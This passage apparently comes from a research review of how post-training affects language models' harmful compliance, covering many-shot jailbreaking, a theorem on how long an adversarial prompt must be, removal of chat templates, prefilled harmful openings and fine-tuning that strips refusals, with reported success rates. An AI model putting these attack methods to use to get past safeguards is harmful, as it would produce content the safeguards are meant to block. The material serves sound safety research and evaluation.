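Each tuned network in the artificial experiments can be compared with its parent, but Arora and colleagues included the base version of only one large model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted curves for seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their tasks included reasoning questions, personality questions about traits such as narcissism, and harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

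For the Llama pair, Arora and colleagues report that post-training lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but that with enough examples both models became nearly certain of the harmful source. They conclude that alignment "merely reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not its learnability". Their own appendix makes this doubtful, because the other parameters changed too:

| Task | K, base → post-trained | P₊, base → post-trained |
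|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 → 0.035 | 0.85 → 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 → 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 → 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 → 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 → 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 → 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 → 0.99–1.00 |

The ranges cover answers that express a trait and answers that reject it. K fell by more than half on personality questions, which by itself would slow learning from examples, but more than doubled on harmful requests. The rate also depends on P₋, which the paper doesn't list, so the published parameters can't show which model has the higher rate. If P₋ were 0.01 for both Llama models, the odds on harmful requests would double about every 10 examples in the base model and every 5 in the post-trained one. If P₋ were 0.3 for both, the base model would learn faster.

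The fall in P₊ on harmful requests matters more for the gap. As examples accumulate, the probability in the formula approaches P₊, so the fitted curves level off at 85% for the base model and 39% for the post-trained one. A gap of about 45 points would remain however many examples were added.

That figure is based on the probability of one fixed compliant phrase at the start of the answer, which Arora and colleagues measured to avoid the cost of a judge model. It doesn't directly measure harmful compliance, because a post-trained model may comply in different words, or write the phrase and then refuse.

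The Bayesian formula also fits the data no better than rival formulas. Averaged over the seven models and all tasks, its error was 16.3% of the mean probability, compared with 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.8% for a power law. On harmful requests alone, its error ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for Gemma 2B. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The formula did best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but only for the small artificial models. Much of this advantage disappeared when the rival formulas were fitted to more of the curve.

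### Intercept and slope

Other researchers describe the effect of repeated examples with a power law. They compute the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a fixed harmful answer, so a lower number means that the answer is more likely. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) first reported that this number falls as a power of the number of examples, across several models and kinds of harmful behaviour. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning changes only the line's intercept, not its slope.

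Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that fine-tuning can change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were ordinary conversations, and others were runs of harmful or insulting answers that ended with an appropriate reply. They compared this post-trained model before and after the extra training, so the result isn't direct evidence about the base model.

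They tested the two versions on three sets of harmful questions and one of insults, with up to 48 examples in the context. These are the results when the examples did not use the model's own chat template:

| Test set | Slope, before → after | Intercept, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | −0.022 → −0.013 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Harmful questions 2 | −0.003 → 0.003 | 0.18 → 0.21 |
| Harmful questions 3 | −0.007 → 0.001 | 0.19 → 0.18 |
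| Insults | −0.013 → 0.005 | 0.37 → 0.37 |

The slope rose on all four sets, while the intercept barely changed on two of them. The extra training used other examples from the first set and the insults but none from the second and third sets, so the improvement extends beyond the training sources. On the longest contexts, two judge models rated many of the original model's answers as inappropriate, but almost none after the extra training. After that training, the model could still learn a harmless numerical task from examples, so training can weaken learning from harmful examples without destroying in-context learning in general.

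A flatter slope on these axes isn't necessarily a lower rate in the Bayesian formula. The invented models both have r = 2. If we treat the probability of the harmful source as the probability of the harmful answer, the base model's curve has an average slope of −2.2 on logarithmic axes between 1 and 8 examples, and the post-trained model's has a slope of −0.66. Each example doubles the odds in both models, but the post-trained line is much flatter because that model starts so far from compliance that the first few doublings make little difference to the logarithm of the probability.

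The positive slopes are stronger evidence that the rate changed. If r is above 1, more harmful examples can only make the harmful answer more likely, however low the starting point. After the extra training, more examples made it less likely on the second set and on the insults, so if the Bayesian account is right, r must have fallen below 1. A simple explanation is that the model learned that a run of harmful examples predicts a refusal, since every such run in the training data ended in a good answer.

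On the first set, the slope stayed negative, so a long enough context might still work. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that this would take about 250 examples, roughly four times as much text as their context allowed. The estimate assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the range they tested.

### Whether harmless examples count

Real contexts usually mix harmful and harmless requests. If a model learned only that "the assistant complies", helpful answers to harmless questions would also push it towards harmful compliance. In the Bayesian formula, a harmless example's effect depends on how likely each source is to produce it. An assistant that answers everything and one that refuses only harmful requests would both answer a question about gardening, so the likelihood ratio should be near 1. It falls below 1 if the harmful source rarely produces ordinary conversations like this.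 It could rise above 1 if the harmless source is an overcautious assistant that often refuses harmless requests.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found all three patterns. They varied the numbers of harmless and harmful examples separately and tested four post-trained models on 1,404 harmful requests, using a classifier to detect refusals. With the total number of examples fixed, compliance depended on how many were harmful. This effect was clear in three models and small in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

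To measure the effect of the harmless examples, Dai and Patel fitted

log-odds of compliance = b₀ + b₁ log(harmful examples + 1) + b₂ log(harmless examples + 1).

A negative b₂ means that harmless examples reduce harmful compliance. The last column translates b₂ into the effect of adding 31 harmless examples to a context that had none:

| Model | b₂ | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
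| Gemma-4-31B-IT | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after SFT only | +0.092 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after SFT and DPO | −0.011 (not significant) | 0.96 |

Harmless examples roughly halve the odds of compliance in Gemma and Llama, even though the examples come from general conversations unrelated to safety. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues assume that harmless examples always act as counter-evidence, which fits Gemma and Llama but not the other two models.

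In the OLMo checkpoints, harmless examples made harmful compliance more likely after SFT but had no detectable effect after DPO. Reinforcement learning then lowered compliance overall without bringing the effect back. This suggests that the SFT model's refusals partly reflected a general reluctance to help, which any cooperative example could weaken. Dai and Patel did not test the base model, so it is unclear whether SFT created the effect or the model already had it after pretraining.

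Some 2026 models, including Gemma 4, are still susceptible to repeated harmful examples, though susceptibility varies among recent models. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the mixture, and Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically to resist long runs of harmful examples.

Two of their other results don't fit the simplest Bayesian formula. That formula multiplies together one factor for each example, so the order shouldn't matter, but rearranging the same examples changed the compliance rate by about 13 percentage points in OLMo, 19 in Llama and 35 in Gemma. Their regression also uses the logarithm of the number of examples, so each additional example has a smaller effect than the one before, whereas in the simple formula every example adds the same amount to the log-odds. They don't report which form fits better.

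They also found that models can copy the wording of the examples and still refuse. When every example answer began with a cheerful offer to help, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began 51.5% of its refusals the same way. Arora and colleagues measured harm in this same model by the probability of a compliant opening, so some of what they counted as a return of harmful behaviour may have been copied wording.

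### How long a harmful prompt has to be

The mixture of two sources also leads to a theorem. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a model's distribution over text as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is now a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one and α is the starting weight of the bad component. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and P₋ has an average score of at most γ, which is below zero. In text that P₋ produces, each new sentence must also favour P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as a KL divergence. This β plays the part of log r.

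Under these assumptions, there is always a prompt that brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ or lower, and its length in sentences is at most

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

Lowering α therefore increases the guaranteed length only logarithmically. Suppose β is 0.69, so each sentence doubles the odds, and ε is 0.01. The guaranteed length is then about 10 sentences if α is 50% and 19 if α is 0.1%. Reducing α another thousandfold adds only 10 more sentences, while halving β doubles the length. The theorem applies unless α is exactly zero.

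In a real conversation the user needs more text, because the model's refusals become part of the context and count as evidence for the well-behaved component. Repeated examples contain no such refusals, because someone other than the model wrote the assistant's earlier answers.

The theorem is sound if its assumptions hold, but they are stronger than they look in the formula. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem also requires P₋ to stay badly behaved on average after every possible prompt. A source of angry messages might well become polite after an apology, and the theorem would not cover a component that did so. The result also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that every long harmful text will work.

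Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two components from a real model, so they used substitutes. For P₋, they used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had fine-tuned to show an undesirable behaviour, such as low agreeableness. As they gave the ordinary chat model more text from this copy, its predictions moved towards the copy's, and its behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from α and β.

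This agrees with the theory's account of how the behaviour changes, but it doesn't establish that the chat model contains such a component. Some of the estimates are also hard to take literally. A β of 20, the value reported for one pair of substitutes, would mean that a typical sentence multiplies the odds by almost 500 million. The fine-tuned copy probably differs from the original in style as well as behaviour, and the divergence measures both differences.

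Zhang, Mistry and colleagues looked for the two components in the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. They recorded the activations under different sets of examples and fitted mixtures of one to four clusters to them. Two clusters gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. This is modest support at most, because the contexts were chosen to produce either safe or harmful answers, and their activations could easily form two clusters even in a model with no underlying mixture.

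Wolf and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a pretrained model, providing one of the few comparisons of the rate before and after post-training. Their estimate of β was five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the chat model. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour less likely but also easier to distinguish, so that a post-trained model starts lower but changes faster.

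The way they estimated β could produce such a difference even if the true rates were equal. For the chat model, they fitted a straight line to the fall in divergence over the first three sentences. Their theory bounds the divergence after n sentences by

log(1 + exp(log(1/α) − βn)),

which falls by about β per sentence while α is tiny but flattens as it approaches zero. A pretrained model with a high α starts near the flat part. With a β of 5 for both models, an α of 50% for the pretrained model and one in a hundred million for the chat model, this curve falls by about 0.4 per sentence for the pretrained model and 5 for the chat model. If Wolf and colleagues fitted the pretrained model's curve in the same way, a higher starting point could account for some or all of the fivefold difference in β.

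## Is the context really the same, and is the base model really a base model?

Two problems can distort any comparison of a base model with its post-trained version. The same characters can be ordinary text to one model and strange input to the other. Developers also now often include instructions and question-answer pairs in pretraining, so the base model may already have had some training as an assistant. Both problems usually make the measured gap between the models smaller.

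### Three ways to present the same text

A toxic prefix given as plain text lacks the chat template, the format in which a post-trained model learned to refuse. Adding the template fixes this for the post-trained model, but gives the base model special tokens it may never have seen.

Ettinger and colleagues ran into this problem with Olmo 3. When they put special chat tokens into trial midtraining data, the model kept writing those tokens in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The score fell mainly because the stray tokens stopped the scoring program from finding the answers. When the same template used ordinary words instead of special tokens, the score was 46.02. The team deliberately left the tokens out of midtraining and separated messages with blank lines, so anyone who gives the Olmo 3 base model a chat template is using tokens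 that were not in its midtraining data.

The small Qwen 1.5 base model answers normally in Qwen's chat template, while the Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeats the instruction or writes nonsense in Gemma's. A judge that counts nonsense as harmless would understate the gap between base and post-trained models.

An experimenter can choose between three designs:

| Design | What the gap estimates | Main weakness |
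|---|---|---|
| Raw text for both models | How post-training changed predictions on identical plain text | The post-trained model is outside its trained format |
| Chat template for both models | How post-training changed predictions on text marked as a conversation | The base model may not know the special tokens |
| Raw text for the base model, template for the post-trained one | The difference that users of the two models would see | The gap mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template |

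The last design gives each model its native format. Write H(model, format) for the rate of harmful output. The native-format gap is then

H(base, raw) − H(post, template) = [H(base, raw) − H(post, raw)] + [H(post, raw) − H(post, template)].

If the post-trained model keeps its template, the gap in harm between it and the base model is the raw-text gap plus the increase in harm from removing the template. Measuring that increase doesn't require the base model, so experiments on assistants alone can show how much the choice to keep or remove the template matters.

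### How far refusals depend on the template

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, distinguish chat mode, in which special tokens mark the user's message, from text mode, which lacks them. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat in both modes and counted only the answers that GPT-4 gave the highest of five harm ratings. The mode made almost no difference on AdvBench, where the model gave at most one such answer under any of the prompts they tried.

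They found a clear difference on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests they built from categories in which fine-tuned models often fail. With a minimal prompt, the harmful compliance rate was 2.75% in chat mode and 11.75% in text mode. With a longer standard prompt, it was 4.75% and 16.25%. The template would have seemed not to matter if they had tested only AdvBench, probably because its requests are too easy to refuse.

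Refusals were also easier to lose in text mode, whichever format was used for further training. Lyu and colleagues trained the model further on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and tested it again on DirectHarm4 with the minimal prompt. After training in text mode, the rate of harmful answers rose to 40% in text mode and 8% in chat mode. After training in chat mode, it rose to 34% in text mode and 11% in chat mode.

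Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, provide similar measurements for newer assistants. Their tables call the original assistants "base", but all of them are post-trained models. These are the harmful compliance rates on HarmBench before the team trained the models any further:

| Post-trained model | With template | Without template | Increase |
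|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.18% | 35.44% | 23 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.56% | 17.75% | 6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.69% | 33.94% | 16 points |

By the formula above, the gaps between these models and their base models would be 23, 6 and 16 points larger in the native-format design than in the raw-text design, whatever the base model's rate. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the increases were only 8, 4 and 9 points. Format can therefore change the gap by as much as many of the differences experimenters attribute to training.

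The Qwen model complied with 48.75% of the HarmBench requests when one part of its template was missing, compared with 32.13% when the requests had no template at all. A small formatting mistake in an evaluation could therefore make a post-trained model look much less safe than it is in normal use.

The template may affect refusals more than other learned behaviour. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained several 3-billion-parameter models from scratch, then replaced the special token that opens the assistant's turn with the ordinary word "assistant". Refusals broke down in every model. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions about values and moral dilemmas hardly changed, and Minder and colleagues conclude that values are more deeply ingrained than refusals.

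That conclusion is plausible, but refusals and values were also measured differently. For refusals, most of the tests sampled five answers and counted an attack as successful if any of them was harmful. For values, the team compared the probabilities of fixed options. A choice between fixed options may be less sensitive to format than free text.

All these experiments use harmful requests, so their percentages don't apply to half-finished hateful sentences. If a model gives a mild reply to such a sentence inside the template, it may only be answering the sentence as a message instead of continuing it. The native-format gap would then include the effect of that change of task.

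### Predictions on the user's turn

If post-training changed only what a model writes as the assistant, the two models would differ little in a raw-text comparison. Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, using a coin-flip method that Anthropic researchers had already used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user writes that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one. The text stops just before the user reports the result, so the model must predict the user's next word.

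A neutral predictor should treat the coin as fair. Nguyen measured the bias as

P(outcome that selects the harmless task) − P(outcome that selects the harmful task),

averaged over 400 prompts. These combined 10 harmless tasks with 10 harmful ones, and each combination appeared in four versions that swapped the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin. The swaps cancel any general preference for the word "heads" or for the task that comes first.

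In 13 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the base models' bias was close to zero, with Qwen 2.5 72B as a mild exception. Most of the post-trained models favoured the harmless task, and the bias generally grew with model size. It was 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 14B, which therefore gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%. Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly the other way, which Nguyen can't explain.

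The bias appeared both in plain text and inside a user's turn in the chat template, so it does not require special tokens. Neither format gave consistently higher values.

However, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model had a bias of 0.10, slightly more than the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction data in OLMo's midtraining could be the reason, but Nguyen did not test that. Supervised tuning left the bias almost unchanged in plain text, and DPO raised it to 0.40. A parallel version of OLMo 3, trained to reason at length, went through the same sequence of methods but never acquired the bias. Its DPO data ranked the quality of reasoning, while the other version's data ranked chat responses, so the content of the preference data probably matters more than the method.

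The model might instead have learned what kind of people use assistants. Nguyen argues against this because safety data contains many harmful requests and should make a model expect more of them. Two results support Nguyen's view that the bias comes from the assistant's own preferences. The harmful tasks that a model most disliked when asked directly also tended to produce the largest bias (r = 0.62 over six models). The bias also shrank or reversed in assistants that other researchers had trained to give bad advice in one narrow area, such as finance or extreme sports, although the users in that training data made only ordinary requests.

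Post-training therefore changes more than the assistant's own turns, and a raw-text comparison measures some of its effect, though it is less clear how much. The coin-flip prompts are requests to an assistant even in plain text, and Nguyen leaves open whether the bias would persist if the tasks concerned other people. An angry web page is even less like the training format. A bias in predicting a coin flip is also a much weaker effect than a refusal, and all four assistants that Lyu, Budathoki and their colleagues tested refused less often without the template.

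### Base models that already refuse

Base models also refuse some harmful requests, which suggests that refusal doesn't come only from post-training. In a 2024 test with 100 harmful requests, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

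The gap is larger in other models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that, by a similar count, the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21% of 100 harmful prompts, while a version with supervised tuning refused 99% and the final assistant refused 98%. The base model refused only 1% of harmless prompts, so it was responding to something about the harmful ones, not just failing to answer.

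Counting phrases is a rough way to measure refusals, particularly for base models. It misses refusals that are worded unusually, and it counts answers such as "I'm sorry, I don't know how to do that", which LLaMA 1 often gave, as refusals. Some of the answers that weren't counted as refusals only repeated the request or went off topic.

The wording around a request also affects whether a base model complies. To get an answer at all, experimenters often label the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and a model that predicts text well may predict that an assistant would decline a criminal request. In an informal check, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with these labels alone, and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. Such a description lowers the base model's harmful compliance, so the gap between it and the post-trained model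 looks smaller even though the base model is unchanged.

### Assistant text in pretraining

A common reply is that recent base models refuse because they have already read a great deal of assistant text. Current documentation shows that many have. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3's midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens contains:

- 1.1 billion tokens of instruction data from Tulu 3, an earlier post-training project
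- 5.0 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of ordinary language tasks written as instructions
- about 8.3 billion tokens of reasoning traces, most of them from other language models

The Tulu 3 portion alone has 1.45 million documents, more than a hundred times the roughly 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's supervised stage. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes safety-specific datasets within that instruction collection, and removing them changed little except the model's average safety score. So the Olmo 3 base model has probably seen many examples of refusals.

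*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining on 36 trillion tokens, including trillions that earlier Qwen models wrote as textbooks, question-answer pairs, instructions and code. Textbooks and code may contain no refusals, so the amount of this model-written text is weak evidence of how much safety behaviour the base models learned. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using a post-trained model to write question-answer pairs and multi-turn coding tasks for the next model's midtraining.

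Some researchers deliberately teach refusal in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. Minder and colleagues added short comments in the voice of a principled assistant to about 10% of their pretraining documents. Models like these are base models only in the sense that they haven't been post-trained.

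Assistant text can't fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests even though its training data predate ChatGPT. That rate is close to the average of the three base models. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while those of the two newer base models often resembled a chatbot's. Ordinary web text seems enough for a model to learn that people sometimes refuse. Synthetic data may mainly have taught newer models to refuse in an assistant's style, but three models are too few to separate this effect from differences in size and quality.

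The effect on the gap depends on what the assistant text contains. Examples of refusals make the base model less compliant, so the gap understates the total effect of assistant training. Ordinary instructions may do the opposite by teaching the base model to answer questions competently, including harmful ones. This could matter most for small models such as Llama 3.2 1B, whose base version answered poorly in experiments by Struppek and colleagues.

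Training a base model on ordinary instructions may make little difference to how toxic its completions are. OLMo-2's base model was also trained on the Flan data, yet in the experiment by Waldis and colleagues, its completions of toxic prompts were as toxic as those of the Llama-2 and Llama-3 base models.

### A clean comparison

Olmo 3 suits this comparison too, since its developers documented the data for each stage. An experimenter would test a checkpoint from before midtraining, the published base model, and the models saved after each of supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The difference between the published base model and the final assistant would measure the effect of post-training alone, while the difference between the pre-midtraining checkpoint and the final assistant would also include the effect of midtraining.

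Midtraining also includes mathematics and code, so isolating the effect of the assistant text requires another control. Ettinger and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same number of tokens and compared their general abilities. The version trained with instruction and reasoning data scored 50.7 on average, and the version without them scored 48.8. Giving such a pair the same poisoned prefixes would show how much these data alone change the base model's behaviour.

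Every checkpoint should receive each prefix in two formats, as raw text and as a conversation with the speakers' names in ordinary words. The post-trained models should also receive it in their own chat template, which gives the native-format gap. No format should include a system prompt (an opening instruction about how to behave). With Meta's recommended safety prompt, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate on DirectHarm4 fell from 2.75% to zero, so giving a system prompt to only one of the two models would distort the comparison. The experimenter should publish the rate for every model and format so readers can calculate the gap they need.

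Decoding also has to use the same temperature, restriction on unlikely tokens, and number and maximum length of continuations for both models. A base model may continue past its answer and write the user's next message, so the experimenter should cut every output at the first new turn. The same judge should then read each output with its prefix, without knowing which model wrote the output, and should have a separate category for text that neither complies nor refuses.

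About 1,000 prefixes would be enough to detect most of the format effects measured so far. With one continuation per prefix and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about 4 points, even if the analysis ignores that both models received the same prefixes. The smallest template effect on HarmBench, for Gemma 2 2B, was 6 points.

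## Why the gap may narrow with depth, and experiments that change the training

Post-training can make harmful answers rare without teaching a model to stop one that has already begun. Preference training mathematically allows this, and the usual training data make it likely. Different training can prevent much of it. In one assistant, training on 256 examples of recovery restored most refusals after short forced openings. But light tuning on harmless data left another assistant more toxic than its own base model.

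### The optimum after a poisoned prefix

Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. A forced opening fixes the first part of the answer, c, and leaves the model to choose the rest, s. Dividing the probability of the whole answer by the probability of its opening gives

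p(s | x, c) = p₀(s | x, c) × exp(r(x, c, s) / β) / Z(x, c),

where p₀ is the starting model, x is the request and Z(x, c) makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of the opening has cancelled out. Training may have made that opening a thousand or a billion times less likely, but this has no effect on what the model does after it.

Suppose that the model can only recover or continue, and that every recovery earns Δ more reward than every continuation. Then

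odds of continuing after training = odds before training × exp(−Δ / β).

If the starting model continues in 90% of cases, its odds are 9 to 1. With equal rewards they stay there, and the trained model also continues in 90% of cases. With Δ = 5 and β = 1 the odds fall to 9 × 0.0067, or 0.06, and the model continues in about 6% of cases. The table adds a starting model that continues in 99% of cases:

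| Reward advantage of recovery (β = 1) | Starting model continues in 90% | Starting model continues in 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 77% | 97% |
| 2 | 55% | 93% |
| 5 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Now suppose that the reward model takes 10 points off any answer that opens with harmful instructions, however the answer ends. Such answers become about 22,000 times less likely relative to the rest. But answers that recover and answers that continue lose the same 10 points, so Δ is zero, and the model still continues after a forced harmful opening in 90% of cases. Shallow alignment would be the exact optimum for this reward, and more training with the same reward wouldn't remove it.

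A longer prefix can narrow the gap in two ways. It can make the starting model more likely to continue, and it can reduce the reward for stopping, since an apology after a complete set of instructions prevents little harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the starting model continues a short prefix 90% of the time and Δ = 5, the gap is 84 points. If it continues a longer prefix 99% of the time and Δ = 2, the gap is 6 points.

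The starting model has usually already been through supervised tuning, which may have changed the odds. If supervised tuning made the model better at answering questions and so doubled the odds of continuing from 9:1 to 18:1, equal rewards would leave the final model continuing 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the base model. This could be one reason Struppek and colleagues found that post-trained Llama models complied more often than their base models after a forced opening.

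Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, present a version of the objective with an added term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well. When the prompt is a half-finished hateful sentence from the web, this term would tend to make the model's continuation more like the base model's.

When the toxic text is in the prompt, x already includes it, so the original formula applies. If the extra reward for refusing is the same however many harmful examples come before the request, training lowers the log-odds of compliance by the same amount, Δ/β, at every number of examples. In the Bayesian account of repeated examples, this lowers the starting point but leaves the rate unchanged. The rate would change only if the extra reward depended on the number of examples.

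In practice β is often small. Li and colleagues used 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 has the same effect as an advantage of 5 at β = 1. Reward scales are arbitrary, so we can't predict the size of the gap from these values, but even a mild preference for recovery could be enough for the model to recover at the optimum. Many assistants nevertheless continue a harmful answer after 25 tokens. Either their rewards hardly favour recovery, or training stops far from the optimum in these contexts. Scoring recoveries and continuations of the same openings with the reward model from training would help distinguish these explanations.

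### Openings that training rarely reaches

In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers written by the model being trained. Qi and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to begin with a refusal will almost never write a harmful opening, so it will almost never receive a penalty for continuing one.

In the worked example, with a 90% starting rate, Δ = 5 and β = 1, learning to recover improves the objective by about 2.3 points after the KL penalty when the model has already begun a harmful answer. But if the model writes such an opening once in 100,000 answers, the average improvement is only about 0.00002 points, so the incentive to learn to recover is weak. A training run that sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests would also encounter the opening only about once.

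Supervised tuning doesn't cover these contexts for a simpler reason. People who write example answers to harmful requests refuse from the first word, so the training data doesn't include answers that give two steps of a harmful recipe and then decline to go on.

DPO doesn't depend on the model's own sampling, because a complete harmful answer can appear in the data as the rejected one. But the preferred answer is normally a refusal from the first word, so the data do not compare two endings of the same harmful opening. The loss also depends only on the total log-probability of each answer. If training needs to lower the log-probability of a harmful answer by 50, the loss is the same whether the first token's log-probability falls by 50 or each of 100 tokens' falls by 0.5. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the first harmful token has probability zero and all the later ones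 have probability one. The whole answer then has probability zero, but the model will still complete it if someone supplies the first token.

### Gradients along an answer

The loss allows both solutions, so the outcome depends on which tokens training changes most. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that training changes the first few tokens most, because a base model can already predict the rest of a refusal.

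Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When training raises the log-probability of the correct token, the gradient on that token's score is 1 − p, where p is its current probability. The gradient is therefore 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1% and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99%. A base model rarely begins its answer to a harmful request with "I cannot", so training it to do so produces large gradients on those words. The words after them are much easier to predict and get smaller gradients.

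The formal argument assumes what the paper calls autoregressive consistency. For each request and paired answer in the safety data, and for any small number ε, there must be a position t_c after which the base model always gives the next token of that answer a probability above 1 − ε. The assumption covers refusals and harmful answers alike. Three results follow:

- If a change in the model's parameters can change the scores only by a limited amount, with C as the limit, the gradient of the next-token probabilities after t_c is smaller than C√(2ε).
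- The main contributions to the gradient of the loss, in both supervised tuning and DPO, therefore come from positions up to t_c.
- If the total amount of training is small enough and the derivatives stay bounded, this pattern persists through many training steps, and the later predictions remain close to the base model's.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for ordinary language. They measured next-token probabilities for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than close to 1. They regard this as support for a softer version of the assumption, since several wordings are usually possible at any point in a text.

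The difference between 0.5 and 1 affects the conclusion. In a 300-token answer whose first 5 tokens are hard to predict, the gradients on the correct scores for those 5 tokens add up to at most 5. If the other 295 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, their gradients add up to about 3, and the early tokens dominate. If each has a probability of 0.5, their gradients add up to about 148. These sums are only a rough guide because gradients at different tokens partly cancel, but predictability at the measured level doesn't guarantee that the early tokens dominate.

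To explain the narrowing, the theorem would also need to show that the early predictions move further than the later ones. It only limits how far the later ones move, and the paper assumes that training succeeds on the first tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues then reasoned that if models tend to extend whatever they have most recently begun, harmful text should lead to more of it wherever it appears in an answer. To test this, they placed short harmful passages later in answers that had started as refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT then produced harmful output in more than 75% of cases, so a refusal at the start doesn't keep the rest of an answer safe. The experiment is good evidence for the tendency, but it doesn't show that small gradients during safety training caused it.

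Bach and colleagues explain weak training at later positions differently. They argue that the signal to later tokens is diluted because those tokens depend on longer contexts, and that early tokens benefit because they influence every later prediction. The main text of their paper reports no gradient measurements to support this. The argument also has a gap. All these models are transformers, which apply the same weights at every position, so early tokens have no separate parameters that could receive more of the signal.

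Their formula for accumulated error is harder to accept. It adds up the divergence between the post-trained and base models at earlier positions, weighted by each position's influence on the current one. A larger departure from the base model therefore counts as a larger error, even though safety training is supposed to produce that departure.

Direct measurements exist for the reverse process, in which training removes refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that the loss and the gradient were both much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer. Gradients probably also concentrate on early tokens when training first installs refusals, since the opening has to change in both cases, but testing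 this would require measurements during safety training.

### Which stage produces the gap

No single stage of post-training reliably reduces toxicity or harmful compliance. Li and colleagues trained four small models, three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B, with supervised tuning and then either PPO or DPO. They used Anthropic's collection of conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. At each stage, the models completed about 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, five times each.

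Expected maximum toxicity rose slightly after supervised tuning and fell slightly after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible and varied between models. This held for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and whether the system prompt was written to elicit moral behaviour or offensive language.

Li and colleagues looked for the reason in the data. Perspective API scored 5.7% of the preferred answers, which supervised tuning teaches the model to imitate, and 8.6% of the rejected ones above 0.5. In at least 85% of the pairs, neither answer was toxic by this measure, so the preference must have been based on something else. At the optimum, this data therefore gives a toxic continuation only a small disadvantage.

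The choice of metric can't easily explain the lack of improvement, because the models' completions became more predictable with training, which should if anything have lowered expected maximum toxicity. Weak training is a more serious possibility, because the two largest models used a learning rate of only 0.00000002, a fiftieth of the smallest model's rate in supervised tuning. But the training was also strong enough to raise the models' rate of agreement with stereotypes from below 0.4 to above 0.8.

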